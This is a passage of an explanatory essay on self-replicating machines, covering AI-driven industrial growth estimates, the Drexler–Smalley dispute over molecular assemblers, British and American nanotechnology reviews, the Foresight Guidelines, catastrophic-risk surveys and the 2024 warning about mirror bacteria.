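| Doublings needed to halve the doubling time | Years until a doubling takes less than a week | Growth in the number of robots by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64-fold |
| 3 | 6 | 260,000-fold |
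| 5 | 10 | 1.1 billion-fold |

If there were a million robots to start with, the last row would mean more than 100,000 robots for every person alive. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that the Earth might run out of room or resources before robots become good enough to double so quickly. As a guide to the fastest possible speed, they point out that fruit flies can double in days and rats in about six weeks. These animals show that complex things can reproduce quickly, but robots, unlike animals, would need chip factories to reproduce.

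Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated a similar starting speed from government records of what every American industry buys from the others. He used a method from von Neumann, who studied self-expanding economies as well as self-reproducing machines. In the simplest case, an economy makes one product, uses up a share u of its output in production, and needs c dollars' worth of buildings and machines for each dollar of yearly output. If the whole surplus goes into new buildings and machines, the economy grows at the rate (1 − u)/c. With illustrative values of u = 0.4 and c = 0.85, output doubles in about a year. Binder did the full calculation for 402 industries, using 2017 production methods and assuming no new inventions, and also found a doubling time of about a year, or well under two years once he allowed for construction delays.

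In this calculation, the replicator is the whole industrial economy. Its closure is complete because it includes the mines, power stations and chip factories that every smaller machine lacks. But it is assumed to make only more of what already exists, so its functional complexity does not grow.

Today's economy could not switch to this kind of growth immediately, because it produces too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder expects total output to take several years to double the first time, and electricity generation to take about four. He also assumes an AI that can do any work a person can, and says current systems are not close to that.

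Raw materials are a common worry. A reader of *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, from Binder's more technical series, calculated that getting today's supply of gold and silver from ordinary rock would cost more than the whole economy. Binder answers such worries by arguing that mining is only about 1 per cent of output, so its costs could rise a great deal without slowing growth much. That is persuasive for common minerals, but less so for scarce materials with no good substitute.

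Energy may be a tighter limit. A reader of the Forethought analysis observed that a solar-powered factory cannot copy itself until its panels have collected enough energy to make new ones. Another replied that this limits present technology but not all possible technology, since duckweed runs on sunlight and can double in a day or two. Binder has designed a minimal solar power system that, by his estimate, robots could double in weeks.

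Economists disagree about how much a few unautomated tasks would limit growth. In the preliminary paper *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti argue that such "weak links" would restrain explosive growth. Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could do it, and output could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This works only if those workers can do the remaining task. Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can replicate, would greatly raise growth, while automating research might not do so by itself. On their account, replication matters more to the economy than automated research, although feedback has appeared first in AI research. In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which follows 12 indicators, found no decisive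 evidence that such a transformation had begun.

Other critics think the timeline in the Forethought analysis is too slow. One reader suspected that a superintelligence could develop nanotechnology in one laboratory in a few days, in which case it would have little reason to spend years building large robots. Whether this is right depends on how difficult nanotechnology is, which almost nobody has tried to estimate, according to Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026). Epoch AI suggests assuming a specific number of AI workers with specific abilities, such as a billion that each match the best human experts, and then working out how long they would need. For an assembler, that would mean listing the reactions nobody has yet performed and the experiments each would take, then estimating how many of those experiments could run at the same time.

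## Expert reviews, disputes and safety rules

Richard Smalley, Drexler's best-known critic, thought an assembler could never perform enough different reactions to be useful. Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called fullerenes, published his objections in 2001. Drexler and his colleagues replied, and the dispute ended in December 2003 with four letters, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

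### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley pictured an assembler as a machine with tiny fingers that pick up single atoms. To control a reaction, he argued, it would have to hold every atom taking part. He called the first obstacle the "fat fingers" problem: the fingers would be made of atoms too, so not enough of them would fit around the reaction. The second was the "sticky fingers" problem: an atom would bond to the finger holding it, and the finger could not let go.

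Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. His assembler would hold a whole reactive molecule, and the bonds inside the molecule would keep its other atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes already do precise chemistry without gripping each atom. As for stickiness, a tool can let go if its load binds more strongly to the workpiece than to the tool. The atom-placing microscope described earlier works this way, leaving its carbon on the silicon when the tool pulls back.

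Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but he said that known enzymes work in water and that living things that use them cannot make a crystal of silicon, steel or most other materials of modern technology. An assembler that worked without water, he said, would need "a vast area of chemistry that has eluded us for centuries". He also asked where the assembler would get its enzymes and how it would detect damaged ones.

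Drexler answered by describing a factory in which conveyors, computers and positioning devices would bring molecules together in a fixed arrangement, without enzymes or roaming nanobots. He claimed that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second and as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley complained that Drexler had dropped the subject of real chemistry just as they were starting to discuss it.

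Smalley's final and best objection was that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm would cause a reaction, but usually the wrong one, because the arm controls too little of their motion. Two reacting molecules with 20 atoms between them have 60 coordinates, three for each atom. An arm that moves one molecule relative to the other controls at most six, three for position and three for angle. Drexler answered that bonds restrict most of the other coordinates, and that if a reaction still goes wrong, the designer can change the conditions or make something else. Smalley replied that he had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work.

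Drexler and Smalley could not settle by letter how many reactions would work, because that question requires experiments. Drexler relied on calculations in his 1992 book, and Smalley on his knowledge of how reactions usually go. The microscope experiments of 2026 partly support each of them. Mechanical positioning usually produced the intended reaction on a prepared surface. On bare silicon it often produced a different one, as Smalley predicted, and the researchers made the outcome reliable by redesigning the tool, as Drexler proposed. Researchers now have some working reactions, but still very few.

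The exchange did less to settle whether gray goo is possible, because Smalley was attacking a self-replicating nanobot while Drexler was by then defending a desktop factory that could build more factories. Both also worried about public opinion. Smalley had read thirty school essays about nanotechnology, and nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible. He accused Drexler of having "scared our children". Drexler thought that false assurances of impossibility would eventually cause a worse backlash, and he twice asked for an independent scientific review.

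The Royal Society reported in *Nanotechnology offers benefits but risks must be assessed* (2003) that many participants in a British workshop thought self-replicating nanorobots were probably physically impossible. According to an opinion piece in The New Atlantis (2004), however, nobody had managed to sustain a scientific case against Drexler. Both could be right, because the failure of critics to disprove a proposal doesn't show that it works.

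### Why small machines might have to be soft

The physicist Richard Jones took a position between the two. He thought nanotechnology could be as radical as Drexler hoped, but would probably look more like a cell than a factory. He argued this in his book *Soft Machines* and in Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), which called visions of Earth-devouring nanomachines "probably wide of the mark".

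His argument starts from how different physical conditions are at the scale of a cell, where water behaves like a very thick liquid. The Reynolds number, which compares a moving object's inertia with the drag of the fluid, is about a million for a human swimmer. For a machine 100 nanometres long that moves a millimetre a second, it is about 0.0001, so the machine stops almost instantly when its motor does. Surfaces also stick together easily, and surrounding molecules constantly knock the machine about.

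Heat makes the machine's own parts shake as well. If a part has stiffness κ, its typical displacement is

x = √(k_B T / κ)

where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At room temperature, a part with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. One with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre shakes by 0.2 nanometres, which is more than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. An arm that floppy could not reliably choose between neighbouring atoms. Drexler therefore wanted arms of stiff, diamond-like material.

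Cells can work with floppy parts because they use random motion and stickiness. The motion carries molecules around until matching surfaces meet and hold, and proteins do work by changing shape. Jones concluded that engineers should copy these methods rather than shrink the gears and bearings of ordinary machines.

A nanofactory could avoid some of these problems by working in a sealed vacuum, though its parts would still shake and its surfaces might still stick. The problems are harder to avoid for a free-living replicator, which has to take in wet, dirty material from outside. So Jones's argument is stronger against gray goo than against Drexler's later factory. It is no reassurance about soft replicators, since bacteria are soft replicators and work very well.

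### What Congress wanted to know

Drexler's request for an independent review nearly became American law in the form he wanted. In May 2003, the House Committee on Science added two studies to the *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*, according to its report on the bill. David Wu proposed a study of whether people could manufacture materials and devices at the molecular scale, and Brad Sherman proposed one on safety. Sherman also had the "possible development of non-human intelligence" added to the ethical concerns that researchers should study. The committee rejected a proposal to reserve 5 per cent of the money for research on ethics and society.

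The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19, according to a summary from the National Institutes of Health. Seven months later, a somewhat different version became law. The table compares the bill as the committee reported it (U.S. House of Representatives, 2003) with the final law, the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (Congress, 2003).

| Subject | House bill, May 2003 | Law, December 2003 |
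|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Molecular manufacturing, including barriers, a timeframe and a research agenda | "Molecular self-assembly" |
| Self-replicating machines and their release into nature | In the safety study | In a study of responsible development |
| Use of nanotechnology in developing AI | In the safety study | In the same study of responsible development |
| Distribution of molecular manufacturing development | In the safety study | Left out |

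In self-assembly, molecules join up by themselves as they bump into one another, as they do when water freezes, without needing an assembler. Chris Phoenix, who worked with Drexler on nanofactories, objected that the law "deliberately excludes study of molecular nanotechnology". Rawstern (2003) published his comment a few days after the law passed.

Phoenix was right about the feasibility study, as Congress no longer asked directly whether anyone could build self-replicating nanoscale machines. But the law still called for a study of whether such machines needed standards or guidelines. It also required the national programme to consider AI "which exceeds human capacity".

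### The British and American reviews

The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published their full review in July 2004. They discussed gray goo in an annex and found no evidence that mechanical self-replicating nanomachines would appear in the foreseeable future. They had seen no support for such machines in peer-reviewed research and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. They noted that nobody knew how to build an autonomous self-replicating machine of any size, and nobody yet knows how to build one that starts from raw materials. Their main safety concern was loose nanoparticles, which people might breathe in.

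Its evidence was a good reason not to regulate replicators in 2004, because nobody was trying to build one and so none could be released. But a lack of published research is weaker evidence about what is possible in the long run, especially when few scientists have studied the question.

*Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of the American review by a National Research Council committee (2006), begins with the question in the law, whether self-assembly can be used to manufacture materials and devices, and concludes that it can. Manufacturers already use self-assembly to make materials such as membranes and simple devices such as medical sensors. A bacterial ribosome, with about 55 proteins and several pieces of RNA, can assemble itself in a test tube.

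The committee thought that simple self-assembly would fail for very complex objects because it has no way to correct errors. If each part has a chance p of being placed wrongly, the chance that all n parts are right is (1 − p)ⁿ. With one error per thousand parts, a 55-part object comes out right about 95 per cent of the time, but a 10,000-part object does so only about once in 22,000 attempts. Cells and factories avoid this problem by checking and sorting parts as they build.

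The committee then considered the broader question that Congress had removed, whether machines could build complex systems with molecular precision. It found this hard to judge because so few experiments had tested the main ideas. Drexler's calculations used accepted science, but the devices they described required tools that did not yet exist. The committee compared them to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 work on rockets, a respectful comparison, since rockets eventually reached space. It also warned that showing a structure would be stable "does not tell one how to build it".

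The chapter concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency that such systems would eventually reach. These quantities determine how fast a replicator could multiply and how much heat it would give off, so Freitas's calculations rest on numbers that the committee considered unpredictable. The chapter did not estimate the danger from replicators. It recommended funding experiments that could link the theory to something researchers can build, and the atom-placing work of 2026 is a small example of that.

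The committee was more willing to extrapolate from the chip industry. It said that if manufacturers kept halving the smallest features on a chip every five years, those features would reach atomic dimensions in about 40 years, around 2046. It added that the silicon transistor would stop working before then, so the industry might have no reason to keep shrinking them.

### Drexler's regret and the Foresight Guidelines

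By the time of these reviews, Drexler was trying to distance himself from gray goo. In June 2004, when he and Phoenix published their paper on nanofactories, he told the journal *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term. In a newspaper article, he blamed "hysteria" for distracting from serious questions about research and international competition.

His view of how manufacturing would work had changed, and he now expected nanofactories to remove the commercial reason to build free-living replicators. People sometimes describe this as a retraction, but he did not say that gray goo was impossible. Even the announcement *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) called runaway replicators "theoretically possible according to the laws of physics".

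The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, had meanwhile been writing safety rules for developers. The Foresight Guidelines came out of a workshop in 1999 and went through several versions. Their main rules on replication are:

- Artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment.
- Developers should discourage evolution in self-replicating manufacturing systems.
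- Devices should have built-in dependence, for example on an artificial fuel or "vitamin" that does not occur in nature, or on a broadcast signal.
- Replicating systems should leave records that let people trace them.

The rules on dependence and evolution correspond to the vitamin, broadcast and encryption designs described earlier. Other proposals include giving devices an expiry date and restricting development tools to people who accept the Guidelines.

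In the October 2004 version, the Foresight Institute accepted that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replication or general-purpose assemblers. It still kept the rules about them because its drafters thought someone would probably develop assemblers. A later version also covers nanoparticles that can pass through the skin or into the brain. The institute suggests that advanced industrial hygiene and environmental health practices may deal with most of the risks from these particles.

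The Guidelines are voluntary, though they suggest inducements such as cheaper insurance. They could help careful developers avoid an accident, but they offer little protection against someone who wants to do harm. Nobody has built a machine of the kind they cover, so there is no way to tell whether developers would follow them.

### How concern moved from nanotechnology to AI

In July 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute surveyed people attending a conference on global catastrophic risks. They asked for the chance that various causes would kill large numbers of people before 2100. These were the median answers:

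| Cause | At least a million deaths | At least a billion deaths | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons using molecular nanotechnology | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| The largest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |

The respondents rated nanotechnology and AI as equally likely to end humanity, and both as more likely than nuclear war, which they put at 1 per cent. But they thought nanotechnology weapons were ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction. Drexler's original gray goo scenario was closer to an accident, so even this worried group did not consider it one of the main dangers.

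These numbers are rough guesses. The survey was informal, and people who attend a conference on catastrophes are probably more worried than other experts. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, although some of those might have meant zero. They warned readers to treat the results with caution.

Later assessments rated the two technologies very differently. In 2015, a report for the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organization, put the chance of civilization ending within a century at 0.01 per cent for nanotechnology and 0 to 10 per cent for AI. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and successful forecasters estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among forecasters. The tournament had separate questions about nuclear weapons and engineered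 diseases but no comparable question about nanotechnology.

These studies asked different people different questions, so they don't measure a trend. Still, nanotechnology went from the top of one list to being absent from another, probably because AI advanced quickly while assemblers did not appear. No new proof that assemblers are impossible explains the change. The difference in progress is a sensible reason to worry about AI first, but it is weaker evidence of how dangerous an assembler would be if somebody built one.

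### Mirror bacteria

The closest recent parallel to the gray goo debate concerns mirror bacteria, which would be soft replicators of the kind Jones's argument does not rule out. Many molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed. Natural proteins use left-handed building blocks, and DNA uses right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. None exists, but in December 2024 a group of 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make one. Some of them had previously hoped to create mirror cells.

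The group's main concern was that other organisms might be unable to stop a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize and break down microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, and mirror molecules would often have the wrong shape. Most viruses that infect bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium, and many predators might be unable to digest it. The group feared lethal infections in people, animals and plants, and an irreversible spread through nature. They thought making such a cell was probably at least a decade away and would take a major effort.

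In the growth equation from the start of this account, the rate R is births minus deaths, so a mirror bacterium need not multiply fast for its population to grow. Suppose an ordinary bacterium has one birth and one death per cell per day, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium might find much less to eat, because many nutrients have the wrong handedness. But if it had 0.2 births and only 0.1 deaths per cell per day, its population would still double every week. Freitas's gray goo would release a great deal of heat as it ate the biosphere. Mirror bacteria could do their damage by infection while weighing very little in total, so a satellite looking for waste heat would not find them.

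The case that such a replicator is possible is also much stronger than it was for gray goo. Ordinary bacteria exist, and mirror molecules have, for all practical purposes, the same chemistry as the originals, so a mirror bacterium in a fully mirrored environment would live as its natural twin does. It is uncertain whether people can build the first one, and how it would do in our environment, where food and enemies have the usual handedness. Researchers can test parts of the second question with mirror molecules that cannot reproduce. Drexler had no living example of an assembler and no comparable way to test it piece by piece.

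The two groups also disagree about built-in safeguards. The Foresight Guidelines treat artificial dependence as a reason to allow a replicator under controlled conditions. The mirror-life scientists opposed creating mirror bacteria even with such safeguards, because they might fail or someone might remove them. These scientists were also less hopeful than Freitas about defence and doubted that countermeasures could protect whole ecosystems.

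Researchers would lose fairly little by giving up mirror bacteria, because chemists can make mirror molecules for medicines without a living mirror cell, much as Drexler's factory would make products without free-living replicators. In 2025, scientists met in Paris and Manchester to discuss where research should stop, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. Opinions differed most about earlier steps, such as making mirror ribosomes, which could help produce useful drugs but would also bring a mirror cell closer. Some researchers feared that broad limits would block harmless chemistry, while others wanted research to stop well before anyone could create a mirror cell.

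A mirror bacterium would be no more intelligent or complex than an ordinary one, and its genome would be just as long, so the 2024 warning is only about growth in numbers. People would also copy this replicator almost entirely from nature, whereas the writers of 2000 mostly feared one that engineers would have to invent.
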